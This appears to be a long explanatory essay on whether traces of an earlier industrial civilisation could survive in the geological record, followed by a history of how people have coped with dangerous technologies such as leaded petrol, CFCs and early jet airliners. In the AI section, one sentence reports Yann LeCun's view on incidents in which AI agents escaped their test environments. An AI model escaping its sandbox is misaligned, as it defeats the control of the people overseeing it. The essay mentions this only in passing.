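Other abrupt events have various proposed causes. Several smaller warmings followed the PETM within 6 million years, and many researchers link them to regular changes in the Earth's orbit. Eruptions in Siberia are the leading proposed cause of the mass extinction at the end of the Permian period, 252 million years ago. Carbon emissions during that event may have peaked at 5 billion tonnes a year, about half the modern rate. The crises of the late Devonian, about 380 to 360 million years ago, are harder to explain. Some researchers suggest eruptions, while others suggest that the first forests broke up rock and sent nutrients into the sea.

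### The timing problem

Speed might seem the best way to tell industry from nature, since humans are releasing carbon faster than any of these events appear to have done. But sediment is a poor record of speed. If mud builds up at 3 centimetres per 1,000 years and burrowing animals mix the top 5 to 10 centimetres, then they mix together material from

5 ÷ 3 × 1,000 ≈ 1,700 years, or

10 ÷ 3 × 1,000 ≈ 3,300 years.

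An event that took 300 years would be smeared over thousands of years in the record. The 500 billion tonnes of carbon that humans have burned would look like a release of 0.15 to 0.3 billion tonnes a year, no faster than the slowest estimates for the PETM, and a geologist in the far future might conclude that the release was slow. The comparison in the table is therefore less telling than it looks.

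The record would still show the change in the sea, because seawater takes many thousands of years to recover. But the geologist could not see that the change began abruptly, which is the best clue that something unusual caused it.

Dating methods can rarely show how quickly an ancient event happened. Some assume that sediment built up at a steady rate, although abrupt events often change or interrupt that rate. Others count layers that seem to match regular wobbles in the Earth's orbit, but it is easy to match them wrongly. Jiang and colleagues interpreted the PETM layers in their Chinese rocks in two ways, which gave durations of 127,000 and 39,000 years. Chen and colleagues' radioactive dating of the Jurassic event has an uncertainty of plus or minus 119,000 years, about 400 times the length of human industry so far. Kirtland Turner notes in *Constraints on the onset duration of the Paleocene–Eocene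 Thermal Maximum* that estimates of how fast the PETM released its carbon therefore differ by orders of magnitude, and the highest exceed the rate of human emissions.

Deep-sea sediment can also miss a carbon release roughly the size of ours. Tens of thousands of years before the PETM, and perhaps more than 100,000, a smaller burst of carbon warmed the planet for between a few centuries and a few thousand years. Jiang and colleagues estimate that it released between 1,030 and 1,765 billion tonnes, two or three times what humans have burned, and warmed the sea surface by a little over 1°C. Geologists have found the burst in rocks from Wyoming and in sediments from several shallow seas, but never in a deep-sea core. Jiang and colleagues ran their model with and without burrowing animals, and concluded that burrowing and the shortness of the burst explain most of the difference between the shallow-sea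 and deep-sea records. They attribute the burst to magma heating the seabed.

The Norwegian core is one exception to the timing problem. Its mud consists of layers about a tenth of a millimetre thick, which formed as microscopic algae bloomed and died each season, and no animals burrowed through them. Mud built up there at 20 to 40 centimetres per thousand years, around ten times as fast as in the deep sea. The collapse of the forests spans at most 6 centimetres, so it lasted no more than 300 years, and Nelissen and colleagues think fires or floods could have caused it within months.

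That is how fast the forests died, though, and the carbon may have taken longer to enter the air. Nelissen, Bats and colleagues (2026) report in *New constraints on the duration of the onset of the PETM* that estimates for the carbon release still range from a few hundred to several thousand years. They have now measured carbon isotopes in molecules from algae in the same fine layers, which should allow a direct estimate. If the release took several thousand years, an industrial cause will be hard to imagine. A release of a few hundred years would be less conclusive, since the earlier burst may have been equally quick and has a plausible natural cause.

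### Markers that share a cause

Schmidt and Frank propose two ways around the problem. Geologists could look for something that nature does not make, such as plastic, a durable synthetic molecule or a large amount of very long-lived nuclear fallout. Failing that, they could look for many changes at the same level in the rock that have no common natural cause.

The second test requires many changes that are independent of one another. Suppose that five markers each appear in one abrupt event out of ten. If they are independent, all five will coincide by chance in only one event out of 100,000. If warming causes all five, they will coincide in about one event out of ten, so finding them together is weak evidence of industry. Erosion, dissolved shells and loss of oxygen can all follow from a large release of carbon, so they should count more or less as one marker. The PETM can therefore match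 the human layer in many respects without being good evidence of industry.

Metals could be better evidence of industry if geologists allowed for erosion. Heavier rain washes more of every metal into the sea, so a rise in chromium might only mean the weather was wetter. Schmidt and Frank suggest comparing metals with other substances that track erosion or that arrive at a constant rate. A metal that rose far more than erosion could explain would be worth investigating further.

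Even a very strange marker can be natural. Uranium ore from Gabon contains unusually little uranium-235, the isotope that nuclear reactors use as fuel. About 2 billion years ago, long before animals existed, water seeped into the ore and set off a natural chain reaction that used up some of the uranium-235. Without that explanation, the ore could be mistaken for evidence of a lost civilisation.

### The dilemma

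Schmidt and Frank treat plastics and synthetic pollutants as unique markers of industry, but humans make them because of their particular history, and nobody knows whether another industrial species would have invented anything similar. A fall in carbon-13 is a more likely trace, since any such species needs energy, but it also has natural causes and so does not prove that a layer is industrial.

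The dilemma matters much more for ruling a civilisation out than for finding one. Polyethylene in 56-million-year-old mud would be enough to identify a civilisation, if the laboratory could rule out contamination from the drill or the laboratory itself, even though other civilisations might have managed without plastic. Finding no plastic would count against a civilisation that made plenty of it, provided plastic lasts that long, but not against one that never made any.

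### A civilisation to fit any rock

It is also easy to defend the hypothesis against any contrary evidence. If the PETM mud contains no plastic, perhaps the civilisation used wood and metal. If the carbon took 4,000 years to enter the air, perhaps the civilisation released it slowly. If most of the carbon came from magma, perhaps industry supplied the remaining quarter. Each reply is possible, but a hypothesis that fits every result predicts nothing, which is why Schmidt and Frank insist on positive evidence.

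Unexplained layers are common. Geologists nicknamed the layers left by the small warmings after the PETM "Eocene Layers of Mysterious Origin", or ELMOs. Schmidt and Frank remark in a footnote that most things that happened 50 million years ago will always be somewhat mysterious.

The remedy is to specify the civilisation before looking at the rock. The claim that a species that burned coal as we do caused the PETM can be tested, because it implies a release lasting centuries and an isotope average near −27. The average of −11 is a poor fit, and magma was heating carbon-rich mud, a natural source of carbon, in the right part of the world at about the right time. On present evidence, that version of the hypothesis is probably false. The vaguer claim that some civilisation existed at some point in 400 million years has survived mainly because it makes so few testable predictions.

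### Fuel for the next civilisation

Schmidt and Frank speculate that a civilisation which ruined itself by burning fossil fuels could create the fuel for a later one. If industry releases enough carbon, the sea may lose its oxygen, and organic matter then accumulates on the seabed. Over millions of years, some of that matter turns into oil and gas.

Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 6,800 billion tonnes of organic carbon were buried in the seabed during the Jurassic event. That is more than ten times what humans have burned, although only a small part of such carbon ever becomes extractable fuel. The PETM also buried carbon. According to *Enhanced marine burial of terrestrial organic carbon through the Palaeocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum*, the rate at which carbon from plants and soils settled into coastal mud could rise by 10 to 50 times.

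Whether the next civilisation could use this fuel is less clear. A commenter on Schmidt's blog post pointed out that a young industrial society has no deep-sea drilling rigs and needs fuel it can dig out near the surface. Ocean mud would first have to end up on land, which could take a very long time. Human industry began with coal, most of which formed in swamps. Volcanoes can also start the cycle without any civilisation, and Schmidt and Frank accept that it may just be part of how carbon moves on a planet with active geology, so the existence of oil is not evidence of an earlier civilisation.

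### Whether anyone has looked

Schmidt and Frank asked for chemists to study how long plastics and other industrial products last in seabed mud, and for geologists to re-examine the layers from past abrupt events for unusual elements and compounds. If they found something they could not explain, palaeontologists could look for a species that might have been responsible. Paddison found that nobody appears to have taken this up.

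Geologists have searched some of these layers for iridium, shocked quartz and tiny beads of glass, which would point to an asteroid or comet impact. They found convincing evidence of one at the level where the dinosaurs disappear, but not for any of the events that Schmidt and Frank compare with ours. The recent studies of the PETM are far more detailed than anything available in 2018, but they were about climate. Jiang and colleagues, for instance, extracted organic molecules from the Chinese rocks to study ancient microbes and leaf waxes. They were not looking for industrial products, so the fact that they reported none is only weak evidence that there were none.

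## Other evidence for or against an earlier civilisation

An industrial species leaves other evidence besides polluted mud. It digs up fuel and metal, moves animals and plants around the world and, if its technology advances far enough, puts machines into space. Its ancestors and evolutionary relatives may also leave fossils, even if the species itself does not.

### Coal and ore

A commenter on Schmidt's blog post cited coal as evidence against an earlier civilisation. The coal that powered the Industrial Revolution dates from the Carboniferous period, which began about 360 million years ago. It was still in the ground when humans began mining it, so apparently no one had mined it before.

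The abundance of coal is some evidence against an earlier industrial civilisation, but it is weaker than it seems. Far more coal is still in the ground than humans have burned. If an earlier species had burned as much as we have and then died out, we would still have found plenty, and might not have suspected that anyone had burned some before us.

An earlier species would also have dug in different places. Peat turns into coal only under a thick pile of younger rock, so a seam near the surface today is there because the rock above it has worn away. Wright (2017), in *Prior Indigenous Technological Species*, points out that land we can easily reach now might have been inaccessible to an earlier species, for instance under miles of ice. Most of the seams an earlier species could reach have since eroded away. If erosion removed 20 metres of rock every million years, an illustrative rate, it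 would have removed 20 × 56 = 1,120 metres since the PETM, including every mine less than a kilometre deep.

Where the land sank instead, mud would have covered the old mines, and some should still exist. Modern miners might break into a seam that was already mined out and find younger sediment in the tunnels. People have dug and drilled through an enormous number of coal seams without any accepted report of such a find. This is real evidence against a species that mined coal on our scale, at least in the basins people have explored. Antarctica also has coal, but ice covers nearly all of the continent.

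Wright thinks that if a global civilisation valued coal or iron, the gaps it left in the deposits might be obvious to geologists for perhaps millions of years. That would cover only the most recent part of the 400 million years in question. Vidal and colleagues suggest looking for processed ore, traces of very large excavations, and places with less of a mineral than geologists would expect from the local geology. However, geologists cannot easily be sure that a mineral is missing, because they have to estimate how much was there to begin with.

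A full deposit is also no evidence about whether a civilisation existed before it formed. Schmidt and Frank say there has been enough fossil carbon for an industry like ours since at least the Carboniferous. A civilisation in the first 50 million years of their window might therefore have had little coal to burn, and so would have left no gaps in the coal deposits for us to find. Much of the world's oil comes from mud that settled during the Jurassic and Cretaceous, some of it during the ocean anoxic events, so a civilisation before the Jurassic could not have used that oil.

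Metals vary in the same way. Most of the largest iron deposits are more than 1.8 billion years old, so they existed throughout the window, though they were not always reachable from the surface. Many of the largest copper deposits formed within the last 100 million years or so, a few kilometres beneath volcanoes, and erosion has destroyed most of the older ones. If a species mined copper 250 million years ago, erosion has probably destroyed its mines along with the ore around them.

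Mining also creates new deposits. Another commenter on Schmidt's post observed that humans have gathered iron, copper and tin into scrap yards, dumps and cities at far higher purity than any natural ore. Over millions of years the iron would rust and water would carry away some of the copper, but the remaining metals might still be an unusual mixture to find in one place. Such a deposit would be much better evidence than a gap in a coal seam, which can have many causes.

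### Animals on the wrong continent

Fossils of animals that people have carried around the world, such as rats and cats, have an unusual advantage as a marker. Plastic and plutonium can only dwindle, but the descendants of an animal that establishes itself on a new continent may go on leaving fossils for millions of years. If somebody had brought rabbits to Australia 20 million years ago, palaeontologists would not need to find the thin layer from that century, because they would find fossils of rabbits or their descendants in much of the rock above it.

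Animals can cross oceans without help. The monkeys of South America descend from African ancestors and were already there in the Eocene, when the Atlantic lay between the two continents. Most researchers think those ancestors drifted across on floating vegetation, so one such arrival is not evidence of ships. If dozens of unrelated animals and plants had crossed in both directions at about the same time, that would be much harder to explain without ships, particularly if there was no land bridge. The mammals that spread during the PETM had land bridges between the northern continents, and a warmer climate made the crossing easier.

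Misplaced fossils are a poor marker for the older part of the window. From about 335 to 175 million years ago, nearly all land belonged to the single continent of Pangaea, and animals could walk across most of it. A civilisation of that period could have carried livestock everywhere without leaving an obviously misplaced fossil.

Extinctions could support this kind of evidence, though they would be poorly dated. Schmidt and Frank note that, many millions of years from now, the large mammals that died out at the end of the last ice age will seem to have disappeared at the start of the Anthropocene. A future geologist might therefore wrongly attribute the loss of the mammoths to industry.

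### Machines beyond the Earth

Wright is mainly interested in what might survive elsewhere in the solar system. People who look for alien artefacts usually assume that these would come from another star. Wright thinks this is premature, since the other planets and moons are at least 100,000 times closer than the nearest star, and complex life certainly exists in the solar system, on Earth. *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018), a workshop report on signs of technology beyond Earth, also allows that such artefacts could have come from Earth, or from Mars or Venus when they were habitable.

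Other worlds are attractive places to search because many preserve things better than Earth does. Wright estimates that weathering destroys most exposed stone and metal on Earth within centuries or millennia, though the largest structures, such as the Great Pyramids, might last for tens of thousands of years. The Moon has no wind or rain, but tiny meteorites slowly churn its surface. Even so, Henrique, Sheikh and Fields (2026), in *Solar System Surface Technosignatures*, cite an estimate that traces on inactive bodies could remain visible for up to hundreds of millions of years.

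Even if such objects survive, people may not have noticed them. *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* (Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu, 2011) estimates how much of each region people had searched closely enough to find an object 1 to 10 metres across. The paper is about alien probes, but a machine from an earlier civilisation on Earth would be equally hard to see. It puts the share searched at 70% to 100% for the Earth, at most half for the Moon, at most a tenth for Mars, and a thousandth or less for the asteroid belt and beyond. The table sets these figures beside Wright's views on survival and the image resolutions that Vidal and colleagues list.

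| Place | How long artefacts might last | How closely people have looked |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's surface | centuries to tens of thousands of years | 70% to 100% searched |
| The Moon | millions of years or more on the surface, perhaps hundreds of millions; longer underground | images show details of 0.5 metres; at most half searched by 2011 |
| Mars | probably a long time, but only if buried, because wind and dust wear the surface away | 1 metre for about 1% of the surface, 100 metres for the whole planet |
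| Venus | uncertain, since volcanic activity may have renewed the whole surface | about 1 kilometre |
| Icy moons | a poor prospect, since their surfaces are young | from a few metres in narrow strips to about 10 kilometres |
| Kuiper Belt, beyond Neptune | perhaps long enough for somebody to find them | a thousandth or less searched |

Artefacts on the Moon could be hard to find even with good images. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu point out that a 10-metre satellite and a 10-metre boulder would look much the same in a picture. Software can help, and Henrique and colleagues describe a program that picks out unusual features without any examples to learn from. On lunar images, it found the Apollo 17 lander as well as fresh craters and volcanic pits. But that lander has been there for only about half a century, and one left there since the PETM would be far more battered. Wright expects any remains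 that old to be underground, where they wouldn't show up in images.

Henrique and colleagues report that nobody has found even a candidate artefact on another world, and that nobody has yet calculated how many could remain there undetected. Vidal and colleagues discuss some angular shapes in a crater on the far side of the Moon, but think they are more likely to be natural fractures or solidified molten rock. People easily see design where there is none. For example, the astronomer Percival Lowell reported a pattern like a spider's web on Venus that may have been the blood vessels of his own eye.

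*A glint in the eye* (2021) proposes searching old photographic plates for objects in orbit. It argues that these could outlast everything on the ground, because plate tectonics would destroy all geological evidence of artefacts on a timescale of a million years. That timescale is much too short, since the ocean floor still has sediment from 170 million years ago. Wright thinks plate tectonics would take hundreds of millions of years or more to remove almost everything. Objects in orbit are also less safe than the argument requires, because sunlight pushes on small ones, the planets' gravity disturbs their paths, and collisions break them up. Wright cites the lack of asteroids in much of the inner solar system as a sign of how well these processes clear it over billions of years.

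Some astronomers think old photographs may already show such objects. A plate taken at the Palomar Observatory in California on 12 April 1950, seven years before the first artificial satellite, shows nine points of light that do not appear on a plate taken half an hour earlier. The same team later reported that flashes like these are rarer inside the Earth's shadow, as expected if they are sunlight reflected off objects in orbit. Others attribute the points to flaws in the plates, and according to Vidal and colleagues, a 2026 reanalysis also disputes the shadow result. Even if the flashes did come from objects in orbit, they would not show who made the objects or when.

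The lack of artefacts in space is therefore weak evidence, and it applies only to species that reached space. Humans have had spaceflight for about 70 of their 300 industrial years. If they had died out in 1950, they would have met Schmidt and Frank's definition of an industrial civilisation but left nothing on the Moon.

### Looking for the builders' relatives

Schmidt and Frank mention another approach, which they leave to others. Palaeontologists could look for species that might have led to a later civilisation-builder and judge them by brain size or social behaviour. Giovanni Mussini, a palaeontologist at the University of Cambridge, carries out this test in *Children of time* (2023).

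Mussini starts from an ability that seems to set humans apart. Many animals learn from one another, but only humans keep improving on what earlier generations invented, with no obvious limit. He argues that this ability depends on several others: high general intelligence, social life, tool use, and culture, by which he means behaviour that members of a group learn from each other. Other animals have these abilities too, so he can ask when they evolved without relying on the human lineage alone. The human lineage alone could mislead, because anyone who asks the question must belong to a lineage that had them all, however unlikely that was.

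Behaviour rarely fossilises, but skulls do, and a cast of the inside of a skull shows roughly how big the brain was. Large animals have large brains whether or not they are clever, so Mussini uses the encephalisation quotient (EQ), which allows for body size:

EQ = actual brain mass ÷ brain mass expected for an animal of that size.

The expected brain mass comes from a curve fitted to a whole group of animals. A common version for mammals, with both masses in grams, is 0.12 × (body mass)^(2/3). For a person of 65 kilograms, this gives about 194 grams. A human brain weighs about 1,350 grams, so the EQ is 1,350 ÷ 194, or about 7. An average mammal has an EQ of 1.

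Living animals with larger brains relative to their body size tend to be more social, use tools more and solve problems better. High relative brain sizes appear late in the fossil record.

| Animal | When it lived | EQ |
|---|---|---|
| *Kawingasaurus*, a burrowing relative of mammals | about 255 Ma | 0.52 |
| Last common ancestor of whales and hippos | more than 50 Ma | 0.47 |
| *Moeritherium*, an early relative of elephants | about 35 Ma | 0.2 |
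| Last common ancestor of living whales and dolphins | about 35 Ma | 1.4 |
| A dwarf elephant from Sicily | about 0.5 Ma | about 4 |
| Dolphins | today | 4 to 5 |

Mussini counts at least eight groups in which intelligence, social life and tool use evolved separately: apes, the monkeys of Africa and Asia, the monkeys of the Americas, whales and dolphins, elephants, crows, parrots, and octopuses and their relatives. He places all eight within about the last 100 million years, and the seven with backbones within roughly the last 40 million. Animals have existed for more than 500 million years, so by his dates all eight arose in about the last fifth of animal history.

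Mussini then considers candidates from earlier times. The favourite has long been the troodontids, small birdlike dinosaurs of the Cretaceous with grasping arms and the largest brains for their size of any dinosaur. In 1982 the palaeontologist Dale Russell and the artist Ron Séguin built a model of what their descendants might have become if the asteroid had missed, an upright green creature they called the dinosauroid. Mussini finds the case for troodontids weak because their brains were about as large for their bodies as those of ostriches and chickens, and did not grow steadily larger before the group died out. Birds with similar brains took tens of millions of years more to evolve anything as intelligent as a crow.

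*Kawingasaurus* is the best candidate from before the dinosaurs. Its EQ was three times that of its closest relatives, and it had a structure like the neocortex, the part of the mammal brain most closely associated with complex thought. But its EQ of 0.52 would be well below average for a living mammal, and it seems to have used its larger brain mainly to find its way underground.

The evolution of mammal brains counts particularly against the idea that industry caused the PETM. Frank once speculated that a mammal might have built a civilisation in the Palaeocene, the epoch that ended with the PETM. Mammals' bodies grew rapidly after the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, but their brains began to catch up only about 10 million years later, roughly when the PETM began. A mammal that had already industrialised by then would have been far ahead of every known relative.

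Mussini attributes the pattern to evolution having had more and more chances to produce very clever animals. If the number of species grows exponentially and each lineage's intelligence drifts up or down more or less at random, such animals become more common over time without any special trigger. He concludes that humans are most likely the first species on Earth to build a technological civilisation, though probably not the last.

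### Problems with judging by brain size

Wright says that nobody knows how to measure intelligence reliably from fossil bones, and Mussini calls relative brain size imperfect but informative. Brains of equal mass can hold very different numbers of nerve cells, and bird brains hold unusually many, so dinosaurs might have been cleverer than their EQ suggests. This weakens Mussini's case less than it otherwise would, because he compares troodontids with ostriches and chickens, which are birds themselves and seem unlikely to develop industry.

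In a 2009 essay in the science-fiction magazine Strange Horizons, Brian Trent imagines a scientist of the distant future who digs up the skull of a capuchin monkey, measures an EQ of 2.5, and concludes that primates were never intelligent enough for civilisation. We might be making the same mistake about troodontids if they had an undiscovered relative that was much more intelligent.

The analogy supports Mussini better than it supports Trent. Capuchins, which are on Mussini's list, use stone tools, learn from each other, and have an EQ of 2.5, well above that of an average mammal. The future scientist would be wrong about primates, but would have found the sort of antecedent that should prompt a search for a cleverer relative. Trent gives *Troodon* an EQ of 0.7, and nobody has found a dinosaur comparable to a capuchin.

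A better objection is that Mussini recognises intelligent animals in two ways, one of which works only for living animals. People know crows are clever because they have watched them make tools. The earliest known crow fossils are about 15 million years old and consist mainly of broken limb bones, as Mussini acknowledges. If crows had died out soon afterwards, nobody would think of them as clever. All eight of his groups have living members, partly because living animals are much easier to assess. Deinotheres, an extinct branch of the elephants' wider family, may have evolved large brains independently, but nobody has a detailed cast of a deinothere's brain.

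Mussini addresses the objection of survivorship bias. He replies that palaeontologists know hundreds of thousands of fossil species, that the record is generally good enough to follow whole families, and that any extinct group could have shown signs of the necessary abilities. This is convincing for mammals, since skull casts from several separate groups show small brains first and large ones later, but less so for birds and other animals whose skulls rarely survive. Even so, apes and monkeys had been developing larger brains long before our lineage split from that of chimpanzees, less than 10 million years ago. If other species needed a similarly long period of development, a civilisation-builder would escape the test altogether only if a whole series of its clever relatives were also missing from the record.

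An octopus has no skull from which to calculate an EQ, so Mussini has to infer the history of its intelligence from its living relatives. The nautilus, which still has the shell that the octopus's ancestors lost, has a simple brain, and the vampire squid, a primitive relative of the octopus, has a small, smooth one. Mussini infers that the elaborate brains of modern octopuses evolved fairly recently, after their ancestors lost their shells and moved into more complicated habitats on the seabed. The inference is reasonable, but this method can't reveal a soft-bodied group that became intelligent 300 million years ago and left no descendants. Such a group matters less to the Silurian hypothesis because Schmidt and Frank probably exclude species that lived entirely in the sea, where it is hard to see how they could light a fire.

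Mussini's explanation for the late arrival of large brains is more doubtful than the pattern itself. Some palaeontologists think the apparent exponential rise in the number of species comes from uneven sampling of the rocks. If they are right, large brains still arrived late, but for some other reason.

### What missing evidence shows

All these searches have come back empty, and how much that matters depends on how likely they were to succeed. Call the probability that an earlier industrial civilisation existed, before anybody looks for its traces, p. Call the chance that we would have missed it even if it had existed m. If there was no civilisation, we are certain to find nothing, leaving false alarms aside. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

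updated probability = pm ÷ (pm + 1 − p).

If p is 1%, then out of 10,000 planets like Earth, 100 had an earlier civilisation and 9,900 did not. If m is 0.9, the later inhabitants miss the civilisation on 90 of the 100. That leaves 90 + 9,900 = 9,990 planets where nobody has found anything, and 90 of those, or about 0.9%, had a civilisation. If m is 0.1, the figure is 10 out of 9,910, or about 0.1%.

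| Chance of missing it (m) | Starting from p = 1% | Starting from p = 10% | Starting from p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 9.1% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 5.3% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 9.1% |

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured p or m, but the pattern doesn't depend on their values. Finding nothing multiplies the odds of a civilisation by m, which can't be greater than 1. If the records are poor, m is close to 1, so finding nothing barely lowers the probability, and it can never raise it. The argument that "we wouldn't have found it anyway" is therefore a reason not to lower the estimate much, but it isn't a reason to start with a high one.

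Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu use the same formula, starting from the assumption that an alien artefact is as likely as not to be on the Moon. With about half the surface searched, they put the chance that there is none at no more than about 65%. Most of the remaining 35% chance that there is one comes from their starting assumption. If they had started with a 1% chance of an artefact, the same search would have lowered it to about 0.5%.

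The value of m also depends on the kind of civilisation. Zalasiewicz would presumably put it very low for one like ours, but it might be close to 1 for a small, clean one. If p is 1%, split equally between the two kinds, and m is 0.1 for the first and 0.9 for the second, a fruitless search lowers the total to about 0.5%, nine-tenths of which belongs to the small, clean kind. Further searches for landfills or coal mines would hardly reduce that remainder. It would also be a mistake to multiply the chances of missing a civilisation in the mud, in the mines and on the Moon as if they were independent, because a species that left little trace in one place probably left little in the others.

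Mussini's evidence is a reason to start with a lower p whether a species was clean or dirty, since either kind would have needed ancestors. If somebody cut p from 1% to 0.1% because of the fossils, the updated probability could not exceed 0.1%, even if every trace of industry had disappeared.

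## The record of human adaptation to dangerous technologies

The claim that people always adapt to dangerous technology is based on the history of how humans have coped with their inventions, which historians know a good deal about. Nobody knows how an earlier civilisation, if there ever was one, coped with its own. Versions of the claim vary widely in strength, and people often defend a strong version with evidence that supports only a weak one.

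### Three claims of different strength

The weakest version of the claim that people always adapt is that humanity has not died out, which is true. A stronger version is that societies have coped with dangerous technologies while keeping the harm bearable. This is a judgement about history that depends partly on who is harmed. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, according to the World Health Organization, and most societies seem to accept those deaths in exchange for having cars. The strongest version is a prediction that people will survive the next dangerous technology too.

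Recent statements of the claim are mostly about artificial intelligence. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published one of the best known, *Why AI Will Save the World*, in June 2023. Andreessen (2023) wrote that "every new technology that matters" has set off a moral panic, in which people come to believe it will destroy the world, society or both. He conceded that many technologies have led to bad outcomes and that a panic may start from a legitimate concern.

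Four months later, Andreessen (2023) was less cautious in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, declaring that there is no material problem, even one created by technology, "that cannot be solved with more technology". He added that people "are, have been, and will always be the masters of technology", but gave no argument for extending this claim from the past to the future.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, prefers a comparison with jet engines. Fortune (2023) reported his remark that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had invented turbojets yet, he said, but they became "incredibly reliable and safe". (Frank Whittle had in fact applied for a patent on one that January, though no jet aircraft flew until 1939.)

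LeCun has not changed his mind. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he is not worried "at all" that AI will wipe out humanity, and considers recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments "totally preventable". In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that developing AI under proper safety standards was safer than building jets (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

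Several commentators made similar arguments that autumn. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, Schlott (2026) called history "a helpful guide". Kitson (2026) wrote in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* that an "unnecessary and overblown existential panic" has greeted every new technology. Pitcher (2026) described a timeline "littered with apocalyptic warnings" in *AI alarmism is all too human*.

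The argument that people cope with dangerous technologies doesn't fit very well with the argument that people who call a technology dangerous are usually wrong. If a technology was harmless all along, nobody had to adapt to it, so it can't be an example of successful adaptation.

### Predictions that failed

Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026) makes perhaps the best recent case for scepticism. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former and future British prime minister, told Parliament that bombers would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Bombers did terrible damage in the Second World War, but Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki had all passed their pre-war populations within about a decade. The war killed roughly 7% of Europeans, about the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which armies fought with pikes and muskets in the seventeenth century.

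Later predictions failed too. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in the 1970s, but harvests grew faster than the population. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, cites the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who wrote in 1979 that the world was moving towards a nuclear war that nothing could prevent. The Cold War ended little more than a decade later.

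These are good reasons to distrust confident predictions of disaster, particularly those with dates. But some of the other predictions on Landau-Taylor's list have not failed. In the main scenario of *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book about pollution and resource depletion, the collapse comes in the twenty-first century, so it is too early to judge that prediction.

Nuclear winter remains a prediction because there has never been a large nuclear war. The theory is that soot from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere, block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. Palladium points out that in 1991 smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells did not rise as predicted, and that in 2017 smoke from Canadian wildfires cleared faster than the models implied. The Canadian smoke did reach the stratosphere, though, as the theory requires. In 2022 a team of climate and food researchers still estimated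 that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people.

People prevented other disasters. Landau-Taylor notes that smog and acid rain receded after wealthy countries made industry install cleaner equipment. Before the year 2000, programmers feared that many computers would misread the new date. *On AI Doom*, a 2026 essay that reviews past technological fears, reports that repairs cost an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion and that many systems would have failed without them. Much of the public later concluded that the problem had been a hoax. Cases like these support the adaptation claim much better than false alarms do, but they also suggest that people adapted partly because they took the warnings seriously.

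### Learning from crashes

Aviation is probably the best example of people learning from failure. The first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. In early 1954, two Comets broke up in the air within three months, killing 56 people. Airlines stopped flying the Comet, and investigators put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal cracked. They concluded that repeated pressurisation had weakened the cabin. Engineers redesigned the aircraft, and other manufacturers learned from the mistake.

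In the Time interview *Yann LeCun*, LeCun says that airliners took "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering" to become safe, and that it would be stupid to build an untested jet and send a thousand people across the Atlantic in it. His version of the claim that people adapt therefore requires engineers to test a technology before many people depend on it and to have time to correct their mistakes. He believes AI will develop gradually enough to allow this, but the history of aviation can't show whether he is right.

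### Leaded petrol

The humanities scholar Alan Jacobs, in his marginal notes on Andreessen's first essay, asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted harm from a technology. The physiologist Yandell Henderson did in 1925, when he warned that lead from petrol would poison people so gradually that most cars would depend on leaded fuel before the public or the government noticed.

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and garages began selling leaded petrol in 1923. The following year, five workers who handled the compound at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning. The manufacturer suspended sales while a government committee looked into the danger. After a study of only a few months, the committee found no good grounds for a ban and called for more research, which the industry largely paid for. Sales resumed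 in 1926.

The deaths at the refinery were sudden and had an obvious cause, but the harm to everyone else was harder to see. Nearly everybody was breathing the same exhaust, so doctors had few unexposed people to compare with their patients. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that people were carrying far more lead than was natural. He had noticed the problem because lead in the air kept contaminating the samples he used to measure the age of the Earth. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and his colleagues found that children with more lead in their teeth had lower IQ scores.

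Leaded petrol first went on sale in 1923. American regulators began to reduce the lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that clean exhaust. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

The remedy worked once governments used it. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990. But the effects of lead on a child's brain are largely permanent. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 points each. Leaded petrol never threatened to end humanity, so it is weak evidence about technologies that might. It is also a poor example of coping with bearable harm, because governments took about fifty years to act on Henderson's warning.

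### CFCs and the ozone layer

Midgley also led the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants in 1928. At the time, many refrigerators used toxic or flammable gases. CFCs were neither, and they hardly reacted with anything.

Because they hardly react, they survive long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light, in two steps:

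Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so it can repeat the process many thousands of times.

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy ozone in the stratosphere, before anyone had measured any damage. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol cans in 1978, but production for other uses continued. In 1985 three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40%. No one had predicted such a severe loss there, because chemists had not allowed for reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and every country has since joined.

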